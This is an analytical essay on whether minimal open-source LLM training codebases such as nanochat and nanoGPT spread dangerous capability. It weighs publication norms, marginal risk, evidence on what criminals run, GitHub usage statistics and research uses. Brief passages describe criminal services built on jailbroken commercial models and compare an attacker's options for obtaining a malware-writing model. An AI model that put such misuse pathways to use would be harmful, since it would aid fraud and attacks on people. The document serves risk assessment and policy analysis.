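Publishing a method can also help the people who defend against its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when attackers gain more from publication and when defenders do. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. The same is true of defenders, who also gain little if no effective defence exists or if there is no practical way to spread it.

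Publishing a software flaw often makes people safer, at least if the maker is warned first. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver it to everyone. Misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In a fraud Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and a software update can't change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will help misuse more than protection. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, which they accept might still outweigh the harm.

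They argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. Weights mostly help people who can't afford to train a model, while code mostly helps less capable groups, because highly capable ones could reconstruct it from the scientific paper. A minimal codebase probably extends the zone to even less experienced people.

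This alone doesn't make the codebases dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how much an attacker would need besides the published work. An attacker with nanochat and a rented server has everything needed to match GPT-2, but to build a model that could give real help with serious harm, they would still need nearly everything nanochat leaves out.

Shevlane and Dafoe don't think researchers should justify publishing by pointing to someone else who has published or soon will, because everyone can do that. This would rule out defending minGPT as only a tidier version of code that was already public. Instead, they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but deleting one teaching program would achieve almost nothing, so a norm that made the knowledge scarce would have to cover textbooks, university courses and papers too.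 OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that nobody could control research in this area without slowing the progress of AI as a whole.

### How teaching code could matter

The most obvious way teaching code could spread capability is by training people. Leahy had never worked with a transformer before his replica, and a year later he helped found EleutherAI. One example proves little, and supporters of open access could cite it too, because EleutherAI has since done safety research. But it shows that a beginner who rebuilds a small model can soon be part of a group building much larger ones. Pilz and colleagues remark that, as the leading developers publish less, efficiency improvements spread mainly when employees change companies. Teaching codebases don't contain what those employees know, but they increase the number of people who would understand it.

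These codebases also give efficiency research a common test bed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small GPT-2 to a fixed validation loss on an 8×H100 node, and the fastest run wins. They all work from the same code, so a useful idea shows up as time saved. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under two and a half minutes in late 2025. According to the note by Karpathy that Willison quotes, many of the later improvements to nanochat came from this contest, so anyone who downloads nanochat gets them too.

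In 2025, a contestant summarised the latest improvements on a forum where many readers work on AI safety, and some readers questioned whether he should have. One objected that many of these methods had not appeared outside the contest's code. He thought the forum should not help open capability research even slightly, and that a well-written post therefore did more harm. Another said he had long kept his own ideas about capabilities offline, because progress would be slow if everyone published such ideas only when doing so was clearly good. But another reader pointed out that competent organisations already knew about the contest, and that its results help people forecast how fast training methods will improve.

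The contestant replied that he was a hobbyist with six months' experience and that the labs were surely far ahead of him. He compared the discussion to asking whether a school chemistry class encourages nuclear weapons. Another reader thought biology was a better comparison, because so much there remains untried that an amateur might stumble on something new. But he likened the speedrun to finding better ways to grow a common, harmless bacterium, and thought it unlikely to help the leading companies much. He advised contestants to watch for when they find something those companies would use.

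Most of this discussion was about whether the speedrun accelerates progress at the frontier by helping the laboratories. If the laboratories already know every trick in the contest, publishing the tricks doesn't speed them up, but it still helps everyone who didn't know them. The contestant's defence is therefore a good answer to the worry about frontier progress, but it doesn't address proliferation.

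Published code also can't be taken back. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. This applies at least as well to a program of a few thousand lines, since people can copy it in seconds and rewrite it from memory once they understand it. Governments that later decided to restrict knowledge of pretraining would be too late. A norm against publishing would also be hard to establish. Shevlane (2023), in *The artefacts of intelligence*, drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and found that such restrictions have an "insecure footing" in the field, because its members routinely share their software and expect others to do so.

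But a training program, unlike a set of weights, is useless without chips and data, and governments can restrict access to large clusters of chips long after the code has spread. Publishing code therefore permanently gives up control over only one of these three inputs, and it may not be the most important.

### Are the models too weak to matter?

People who hold the proliferation view can accept the objection that a model at the level of GPT-2 can't help anyone do serious harm. They reply that costs keep falling, so the same few hundred dollars will buy a stronger model each year, and that someone who has learned to train a small model has many of the skills needed to train a larger one.

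Costs are falling, but the reply relies heavily on a rate that Karpathy estimated for a single, fairly easy target. They may fall more slowly for models that depend on scarce data or long reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how far the skills carry over to larger training runs. Pilz and colleagues caution that training with very large amounts of computing is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers, and a beginner can't practise that on one server.

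Most people who want to misuse a model would still do better to download one than to train their own, because open-weight models are improving too. This is a bigger problem for the reply, and cheaper training doesn't solve it as long as companies keep releasing strong models for free.

The proliferation view is more convincing when people can't download the kind of model they want, as with specialised biological models that nobody has published. Data filtering of the kind EleutherAI tested could create another such case. If companies filtered the training data of their open models this way, a determined group might do better to pretrain its own model on unfiltered text than to retrain a filtered one. Knowing how to pretrain would then be more useful to someone planning misuse than it is now. Making the model good at biology would still take far more computing power than nanochat's usual budget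 buys today.

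## The case that they change little because other inputs matter more

The third view is that training code is the cheapest and most replaceable input to a capable model. A developer also needs computing power, data, skilled people and the money to pay for them. Better code helps little without these, and developers who have them can easily find code. If Karpathy deleted nanochat, learners could use Raschka's notebooks, the CS336 course materials or EleutherAI's public training code, or ask a coding agent to write something similar, whereas chips have no such substitute.

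### What goes into a frontier model

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, was for xAI's Grok 4. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 13 million times as much computing as the first nanochat run. At nanochat's rental price and efficiency, it would cost about $900 million, although nanochat could not spread the work over more than one machine. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates from Epoch's database that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

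Skilled people are the other large expense. In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models of GPT-4's generation, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. More recent figures cover whole companies rather than single models. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports Anthropic's figures from its prospectus, and Epoch AI has compiled figures for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock market filings.

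| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Staff | 42% together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

Computing accounts for about three-fifths of spending at all three companies, although Anthropic is far larger than the other two. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather than developing models. Serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

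Data has no row of its own because its cost is spread across licences, contractors and the computing that generates synthetic text. The one large public figure is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books that Anthropic used in training, mentioned in BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*. The settlement exceeds Poleg's estimate for any single training run, but it is a payment for past infringement and not a normal price for text.

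The table has no row for code either. Its cost is included in salaries and in the computing that engineers use to test their work, and it can't be small, since a laboratory's training system runs to millions of lines. So the claim that code is the cheapest input is true of programs like nanochat, which are short enough for one person to write and free to copy, but not of the code that trains frontier models, which no minimal codebase provides.

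Anthropic argues in its prospectus that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". It has a reason to say this, since it is asking investors to pay for chips. But the claim is consistent with its own spending, which rose sharply between 2023 and 2026 while readable training code remained free. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

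### Marginal risk

Even if code is a minor input, publishing it could still do some harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

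Their framework has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst next gives evidence that the release adds to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They add that these six are insufficient to show an increased risk, though not necessarily wrong.

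They also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and bypass its safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote the framework for open weights and did not apply it to training code. Extending it to nanochat has to start with a specific threat. Suppose a few fraudsters with $1,000 and some programming skill want a model that writes scam messages and never refuses. They can already write the messages themselves, disguise their purpose from a commercial chatbot, download a model or train a small one with older teaching code. Existing defences such as email filters, banks' checks on payments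 and fraud laws work in much the same way whoever or whatever wrote the message.

The fraudsters could spend their $1,000 training a model with nanochat, but it would write worse than one they could download for free, so nanochat adds almost no risk. Defenders would have no account to close and no way to recall the code, but they already face both problems with downloaded models. This assessment mainly assumes that strong open-weight models will stay free and remain better than anything trained for $1,000. It would need to be redone if companies stopped releasing them.

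The framework has limits, some of which its creators acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It also compares each release with everything already public. If a hundred teaching programs were available, each would look harmless because the other ninety-nine were public too, even if thousands of people had learned to train models from them. Shevlane and Dafoe had a similar reason for rejecting the argument that somebody else will publish anyway. A low marginal risk is a good reason not to worry about nanochat, but it doesn't show that the whole body of public training knowledge is harmless.

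### What people who misuse models run

Security companies that studied criminals' use of language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly found them using commercial services or modified versions of downloaded models. If minimal codebases mattered much to misuse, some criminals would probably be training their own models by now.

Even well-resourced groups use commercial services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers, and they used ordinary Claude models. Google found in 2025 that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using its Gemini models at every stage of their attacks. But each company sees only its own platform, so neither can tell how much misuse happens elsewhere.

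Criminals also sell AI services to one another, often by subscription. The security firm Rapid7 concluded in 2026 that most of these services don't appear to rely on models the sellers built. They typically combine commercial models, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and fine-tuned open weights. The sellers of one such service, Xanthorox, advertised it as an independent model, but according to Google it ran on jailbroken commercial services. The sellers evidently thought a model of their own would attract customers, yet they pretended to have one instead of training it.

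Criminals' use of downloaded weights seems to have grown during 2026. At the start of the year, Check Point Research found that more of them were investing in models they could run themselves. These models still performed worse than commercial ones, and fine-tuning was mostly an aspiration. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of the year, describes individuals increasingly running AI tools on their own machines. ReliaQuest found criminals turning to uncensored versions of open models such as Qwen and Mistral, accepting weaker performance in return for privacy and a model that no provider could cut off.

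Much of this evidence is indirect. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that were labeled as having no safeguards. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, but many users probably had harmless reasons. *Dark AI*, by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, finds that 22% of the underground posts it studied concerned uncensored models. About 70% of those models were adapted open-source ones, and the rest were public models with jailbreak prompts already installed. Forum posts show what criminals discuss, which may differ from what they use.

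Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists custom models among the goods on underground markets, and a few of these could have been trained from scratch. A group that trained a model privately and never advertised it would also be hard to detect. But the security firms have good reason to publicise such a discovery, since they sell protection against new threats. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for fraud and hacking, but weak for biology, where a single capable group would matter more than thousands of forum posts.

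### One person's three options

Suppose someone with basic programming skills and $1,000 wants a model that will help write malicious software.

Training from scratch with nanochat costs from about $50 for a model at the level of GPT-2 to $1,000 for a better one that still often makes up facts. Spending much more would not solve the problem. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series, which dates from 2023, cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

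Fine-tuning a downloaded model is cheaper because somebody else has paid for pretraining. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of examples, the formula from the first nanochat run gives:

*C* ≈ 6 × (30 billion) × (10 million) = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about a twentieth of the computation used in that run, and it would cost less than $10 on the same rented machine, even at half the efficiency. Preparing good examples and repeating failed attempts would cost more, but someone who only wants a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has already modified.

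Paid access costs more each month but requires no training. R&D World cites $252 a month per developer for early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, though a lighter user would pay less.

| Option | Cost | Resulting capability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch with nanochat | $50 to $1,000 | Roughly GPT-2 or somewhat better; solves few school mathematics problems | The model is too weak to help |
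| Fine-tune a current open-weight model | Under $10 of computing per attempt; nothing for a model already modified | Close to that of the original model, which may be a competent programmer | Preparing examples, and a machine to run the model on |
| Pay for a commercial model | About $250 a month for heavy use | The highest available to the public | Safeguards, monitoring and closed accounts |

Training a model from scratch is an attacker's worst option, and the alternatives are getting better. Lawfare discusses an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and relied on them for most of the technical skill. It argues that the same person could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 running on their own machine. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk of automated searches for software flaws as low in 2024, when they knew of no case in which attackers had used open models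 for this. That rating now looks out of date, but stronger free models also make nanochat even less useful to an attacker.

### When the inputs affect one another

People who hold this view tend to treat the inputs as separate, so that a model is only as good as the scarcest of them:

capability = min(computing, data, code, skill)

If the scarcest input sets the result, a developer who scores 2 for computing, 5 for data, 9 for code and 4 for skill gets a 2, and better code changes nothing. This formula is crude, since developers can partly make up for one input with another, but it shows why the value of code depends on who is using it. A safety researcher comparing two small models may need only $75 of computing for each, so skill or code could easily be the scarcest input. For a general-purpose model able to help with serious harm, the scarcest input is almost always computing. This supports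 the claim that small codebases help safety research more than misuse.

A teaching program can also improve people's skills. That would matter most to people who already have chips, such as a university department or a newly funded company. It might also matter to criminals, because Check Point found that few of them manage to fine-tune a model. nanochat shows how to format conversations, fine-tune on them and test the result, so it is more likely to help criminals adapt a downloaded model than train a new one. But the effect is probably small, because simpler fine-tuning tools are available and thousands of people have already published modified models.

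Good code can also save computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for released models used 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A developer who learns what worked can skip some of those experiments. Developers can learn some of this from nanochat, such as its ratio of training text to parameters.

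It is unclear how much followers save in practice. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs, because they would need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a conclusion. MiniMax may also have learned more from a rival's model than from anyone's code. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on.

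The view is weakest for small specialised models, which may need so little computing that chips are no longer the scarce input. A training run of 10^20 FLOP, about the size of AlphaFold's, would cost roughly $180 on nanochat's machine at the same efficiency. If the final run took the same share of total computing as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would need about $800 to $1,900 of computing. Those companies mainly build general-purpose models, so their shares are only a rough guide.

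For such a project, data and scientific expertise would be scarcer than chips. A readable program might give a biologist who had both, but had never trained a neural network, the missing input. There might also be no comparable model to download, so the marginal risk could be much higher than in the fraudsters' case. The biologist would still have to make something physical from the model's output. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger defences may be possible at later stages.

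## Who uses the code, by stars, forks, papers and courses

Each of the three views assumes a different main group of users: students and safety researchers, people who want a powerful model of their own, or people who would have managed just as well without these codebases. GitHub, where Karpathy publishes his code, counts how many people bookmark (star) or copy (fork) each project. These counts cover tens of thousands of people but include almost no information about them. Papers and course materials usually explain why people wanted the code, though they cover far fewer people.

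### Stars and forks

Starring a project on GitHub saves it to a user's personal list and adds one to its public star count. Forking it creates a copy under the user's own account that they can change without affecting the original. The star and fork counts for minGPT and nanoGPT come from Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software. The figures for nanochat come from oosmetrics' *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), and those for Karpathy's other projects come from Good First Issue's *karpathy repositories*.

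| Project | Date | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGPT | late May 2024 | 19,042 | 2,335 | 12.3 |
| nanoGPT | late May 2024 | 32,417 | 4,920 | 15.2 |
| nanoGPT | 17 March 2025 | 40,102 | 6,598 | 16.5 |
| nanochat | 8 March 2026 | 44,824 | 5,940 | 13.3 |
| autoresearch | about June 2026 | 81,130 | 11,800 | 14.5 |
| build-nanogpt | about June 2026 | 5,243 | 827 | 15.8 |
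| char-rnn | about June 2026 | 12,033 | 2,628 | 21.8 |
| LLM101n | about June 2026 | 37,263 | 2,051 | 5.5 |

In autoresearch, AI agents run experiments on a small nanochat model. The build-nanogpt code accompanies a video lecture on nanoGPT, and char-rnn, an older program, trains networks of an earlier design to write text letter by letter.

Some later star counts have no matching fork counts. nanoGPT had 48,820 stars around November 2025, according to SourcePulse's *nanoGPT by karpathy*, and nanochat had 54,869 around June 2026, according to SourcePulse's *nanochat by karpathy*. The teaching codebase with the most stars is Raschka's LLMs-from-scratch, which passed 100,000 in 2026 (Raschka, *LLMs From Scratch Reaches 100,000 GitHub Stars*). These counts can't be added together, because one person may well have starred all of the projects.

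Repositories gain most of their stars around launch. nanochat gained about 9,000 a month in its first five months, but 1,609 in the 30 days before SourcePulse's count in June. Its total of 54,869 therefore mostly reflects how many people heard about it when it was new, and Karpathy has a very large following.

Forking a repository suggests more serious interest than starring it, since people have little reason to copy code unless they might run or change it. Consistent with this, LLM101n has less than half as many forks per star as any other project in the table. Its repository has no code to run, only an outline of the course that Eureka Labs is developing.

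nanochat's ratio of forks to stars is a little lower than nanoGPT's, perhaps because it needs a more expensive machine, or perhaps only because it is newer. Between the two dates in the table, nanoGPT gained 7,685 stars and 1,678 forks, or 22 forks for every 100 new stars, well above its overall ratio. People who come to a codebase two years after its release may be more likely to have a use for it, such as a course or a paper. Someone can fork a project without starring it, and can use it without doing either, so nanochat's ratio doesn't mean that 13% of the people who starred it went on to use it.

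Actions that take more commitment than starring are much rarer. In March 2025, 397 accounts were watching nanoGPT, which means GitHub notified them of activity on the project, compared with about 100 times as many that had starred it. In the month when nanochat gained 1,609 stars, people opened only 12 pull requests, which are proposals to change the original code, and five issues, which are questions or reports of problems. These low numbers don't imply that few people use the code, because a student who trains a model for an assignment usually has nothing to contribute to the original project.

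### What a star is worth

Shen and Sood (2026) write in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* that people star projects to bookmark them, to show approval to their followers and to support the maintainer. They also point out that GitHub does not readily show how many people visit a page, which makes the star count more prominent.

Stars can also be bought. In the largest study of this trade, *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star at least 10 of the same projects, with each project receiving stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Ordinary users seldom behave like this, but a seller who has promised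 50 stars by a certain date needs many accounts to star the same project in a short time.

The search found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. GitHub had since deleted about 90% of these projects, compared with 5% of a random sample, so the method probably finds real abuse. Most of the deleted projects appear to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. About a sixth of the surviving projects that the researchers classified by hand were AI or language-model projects, the largest group after spam and phishing.

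This isn't a reason to think that anyone bought stars for Karpathy's projects. Fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month of the study. But He and colleagues found that many very popular projects have some fake stars their maintainers never asked for, probably because sellers' accounts star well-known projects to look genuine. nanochat probably has some too. About 7% of the accounts in the campaigns split their activity between starring and forking, which suggests that some sellers also offer forks, so fork counts aren't entirely reliable either.

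Fake stars would distort the picture more if they brought in real users. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges, 2018) reports that three out of four of the 791 developers surveyed consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it. Shen and Sood tested whether adding stars changes what people do. They chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random, asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. Three months later they detected no effect on downloads, forks or any other activity. The packages were new and obscure and the added stars were few, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of tens of thousands of stars. The result suggests that developers look at more than the star count when they decide what to install.

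### Copies that the counts miss

Many forks contain no new work. One nanoGPT fork in the Ecosyste.ms index had no stars and no forks of its own, and its owner had not changed it in the 11 months since creating it. This seems common. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) looked at the forks of well-known projects that had failed. Half of these projects had at least 400 forks, but for most of them even the most popular fork had attracted little interest, and forks rarely kept a project going.

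The owner of an unchanged fork may still be using the code, because people can edit and run it on their own machines without publishing anything. They can also download it without forking it. GitHub counts these downloads, called clones, but shows the number only to people who run the project. Karpathy could publish nanochat's figure, though it would include automatic downloads by testing systems and repeat downloads by the same person.

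Other copies have no link to the original on GitHub. *Porting nanochat to a TPU*, by tucan9389, describes rewriting nanochat for Google's chips and mentions that several similar rewrites already exist. GitHub doesn't list tucan9389's version as a fork. The Chinese code-hosting site GitLink also has a copy of nanochat. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, wrote his own training program but calls it "heavily inspired" by nanochat. *MiniGPT* (2026), a single notebook that builds a small GPT for learners, uses nanoGPT as a design reference without copying its code. Fork counts don't include this kind of influence, which matters for the argument about spreading know-how because it depends on people understanding the code well enough to write their own.

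Download counts for trained models have similar problems. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, usually a small configuration file, so the total doesn't show what people do with a model. One Japanese nanochat model on the site includes a dummy configuration file that, according to a comment in it, was added only so that downloads would be counted. A model published without such a file might appear to have no users, and a script that loads a model every night would look like many users.

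Download counts for the training text would be no easier to interpret. nanochat downloads the text in numbered pieces, and one of the studies described below used 450 of them for a single model, so the count would depend on whether the site counted files, sessions or people. Some researchers use Karpathy's prepared text without the rest of his pipeline, and some users of the code train on other text.

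### What researchers use it for

Papers are more informative because researchers explain what they did. The description below draws on seventeen works from November 2025 to November 2026 that use or build on nanochat or nanoGPT. This is a convenience sample, so its proportions are only suggestive. It also leaves out safety research, such as Minder's study of planted correlations, so it can't show how common that research is.

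Six of the works study general questions about how language models learn, four are aimed at making training more efficient, and another four use the codebases as tasks for AI agents. Two are for teaching, and one is about building part of a search engine. nanochat is much more common in the sample than nanoGPT, which fits Karpathy's decision to retire nanoGPT.

The general studies mostly need several models that differ in one respect. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) examines creativity in "naive" models trained on filtered data. The researchers chose nanochat for one of the models because its whole pipeline is open, and their filter was the only substantial change. The unfiltered version has 1.08 billion parameters and was pretrained on 21.6 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6*ND* formula, nearly four times that of the first nanochat run. The paper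 has the same design as EleutherAI's study of filtering out biological weapons knowledge, but is unrelated to safety.

Research on tokenizers also requires a new model for each comparison, because a model can't easily change its vocabulary after pretraining. *TokEval* (2026) compares tokenizers by training 24-layer nanochat models with 1.27 billion parameters. Models of this size learned no usable mathematics or programming from ordinary text, so the researchers trained a second set on about 20 billion tokens of mathematics and code. They had enough computing power to do this for only some of their tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same design on four Nvidia chips and adds smaller models of 8, 12 and 16 layers, which it uses only to rank the tokenizers. nanochat's single depth setting makes such a series easy to produce.

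Some researchers choose the code because its settings already work. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trains a transformer to execute computer programs step by step. The run took about a week on one eight-chip machine in a university cluster and covered roughly 500 billion tokens of automatically generated examples. The researchers took nearly all their settings from nanochat instead of searching for good ones. A search would have required many trial runs, so using nanochat saved them computing as well as programming time.

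Another paper in this group, *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026), changes the network's design by adding a way to carry information from one position in the text to the next. It compares the result with ordinary nanochat models, training some of them on up to 120 tokens per parameter, six times the ratio in nanochat's first release. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) uses nanoGPT to study how a model learns which letters its tokens contain. The researchers say they chose small models because they had limited computing power.

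The efficiency papers use nanochat as a baseline to beat. *DGA-Muon* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer (the rule for how far each training step moves each parameter), calls nanochat "a strong and carefully tuned baseline". This matters because a new method can easily look good against a badly tuned one. *Quartet II* (2026) tests a way of training with four-bit numbers. Chips can process these faster than the usual 16-bit numbers, but the resulting model is slightly worse. On nanochat, the method reduced that loss of quality by 15–25% compared with earlier four-bit methods.

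A codebase that is cheap to run also lets researchers study pretraining itself. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) examines whether it matters if developers fine-tune a model with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining. Companies don't usually release two versions of a model that differ only in their pretraining optimizer, so the researchers pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with each optimizer. The models had CORE scores of 0.21 and 0.19. These scores differ only slightly more than those from separate runs of the original nanochat recipe (0.222 and 0.207), so a single pair of models is weak evidence about which optimizer is better for pretraining.

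These papers also show that nanochat has limits as a shared baseline, because the code changes often and researchers use different versions of it. The creativity study used a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 20 tokens of text per parameter. The tokenizer study across languages used a vocabulary of about 128,000 and a ratio of 10.5, counting only some of the model's parameters. *OPTScientist* (2026), in which AI agents design an optimizer, used a vocabulary of 32,768. Comparisons within each paper are still sound, but using nanochat isn't enough to make scores from different papers directly comparable.

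OPTScientist is one of several projects that give the codebases to AI agents. These projects need a task with a clear score and a short running time, and small training runs have both. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents raised the CORE score of a 12-layer nanochat model from 0.162 to 0.224 while keeping training within 90 minutes. Part of the gain came from removing a feature that ran slowly on the researchers' chips, so that part may not carry over to other machines. *CliffSearch* (2026) uses nanoGPT's Shakespeare exercise to test algorithms found by agents. *GitSwarm* (2026) had 20 agents share 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, far more hardware than Karpathy's intended user would rent. The large star count of autoresearch suggests wide interest in this use.

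*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, comes closest to a practical product. Lin and colleagues used nanochat to pretrain a reranker, the part of a search system that puts results in order. It reads the query together with each document in turn and gives the document a score, which determines its rank. Developers normally build rerankers by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Lin and colleagues wanted a model that anyone could rebuild from public data and code, which excludes open weights whose training data is secret. Their reranker was competitive with ones built the usual way, and most of the experiments needed only a handful of chips.

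This result suggests that people who want a useful model need not always download one. Training from scratch can be practical for a narrow task, at least when good public data exists for it, and some people have reasons other than performance to prefer it. But reranking only requires judging whether a document is relevant, not writing or reasoning at length. Lin and colleagues exclude coding and general reasoning from their project and say it would be unreasonable to compete with frontier laboratories in every area.

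### Courses and other languages

The clearest example of a university course that uses nanochat is van Duijn and colleagues' graduate course on AI agents. The nanochat exercise is the first of four case studies in their textbook, and students finish it by putting their model into use and writing a critical reflection. The other three cover reasoning in games, medical diagnosis by several agents, and simulated societies. The course includes pretraining to show students how the models inside agents are made.

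*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a similar exercise for beginners, which took place over a week in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university. Students used a browser tool called Little Language Machine to choose a dataset, train a small model and watch its output change. Before and after the exercise, they explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce strange or wrong text. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight types but did not try to measure how much each student learned. The study is evidence that small training runs can be part of introductory teaching, but it does not show that teachers need Karpathy's code to run them.

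Course use is hard to count. A class of 200 might produce 200 forks or none, depending on whether the teacher asks students to fork the code on GitHub or hands it out as a file. Self-taught learners are even harder to count, but they are probably a large share of the people who star LLMs-from-scratch, the companion to Raschka's book. Besides the basic pipeline, the project now has small versions of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo designs, so readers who work through it learn how several current open models differ from GPT-2.

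People have also adapted nanochat to other languages. Tohoku University has a Japanese version, and there is at least one other, the Hugging Face model with the dummy file. The original tokenizer is inefficient for Korean, and probably for Japanese too, because nanochat's training data is overwhelmingly English. Fine-tuning an English nanochat model on Japanese conversations would leave the tokenizer and most of the model's knowledge unsuited to Japanese. Because nanochat includes every stage of training, developers can instead replace the training text and rebuild the vocabulary. Strong open-weight models already handle Japanese, so a Japanese nanochat is probably most useful to people who want to study or teach how such a model is made.

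### Users' intentions

The papers and courses support part of the access view, because they show university groups training models from scratch to study questions they could not easily have studied otherwise. They contain little evidence that people use the codebases to build powerful general models. The nanochat models in the studies of tokenizers, optimizers and creativity have between 0.22 and 1.38 billion parameters, and the researchers wanted to compare them, not use them as assistants.

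But one would expect people who publish papers to have harmless aims, since someone planning misuse would not announce it. Stars and forks don't show what people want the code for. Even a very small share of harmful users could matter. If one in a thousand of nanochat's 5,940 forks belonged to someone with harmful intentions, that would be about six people, and the totals would look the same. Security companies' evidence about what criminals run is more useful for judging misuse than anything on GitHub.

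A proper survey of forks would first find all the copies. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) proposes identifying them by their shared history of changes instead of by GitHub's labels. This would catch copies that people uploaded separately, but not rewrites such as the one for Google's chips. The survey would then separate active forks from idle ones, which *Bug-Fix Variants* (2022) does by counting the commits (saved changes) that exist in a fork but not in the original.

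That measure is less reliable for nanochat, because a user can train a much bigger model by changing only the depth setting, without editing the code. A fork with no unique commits could belong to someone who never ran it or to someone who spent $1,000 on a large run. A survey would also have to look for training logs and published models, or ask the forks' owners.

It would also need a large random sample to say anything about rare uses. Suppose the researchers examined 300 forks and found none with a harmful purpose. If the true share were 1%, the chance of this result would be

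0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so they could rule out a share above about 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of nanochat's forks is still 59, and anyone with something to hide could work from a private copy that the survey would never include.

A survey of citations would be easier and would provide more information about the benefits. It would have to separate papers that ran the code from those that only mention it, and record the purpose, the size of the models, the hardware and whether the researchers worked at a large laboratory. Measuring the marginal effect would also require asking the researchers what they would have used without nanochat, because a citation count doesn't show how much they gained. A tokenizer group that would otherwise have used EleutherAI's public code saved some time, while a group that would have dropped its study gained much more.

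## What safety research has been done with them

At least two safety-related projects used these codebases to train their models. Julian Minder used nanochat to study planted correlations, and Adam Karvonen used nanoGPT to train models that play chess. A third project, on removing medical knowledge, used a closely related design. There are probably others, since papers don't always name their training code. The better-known safety studies that trained models from scratch, such as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, needed far more computing power.

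### Correlations planted in the training text

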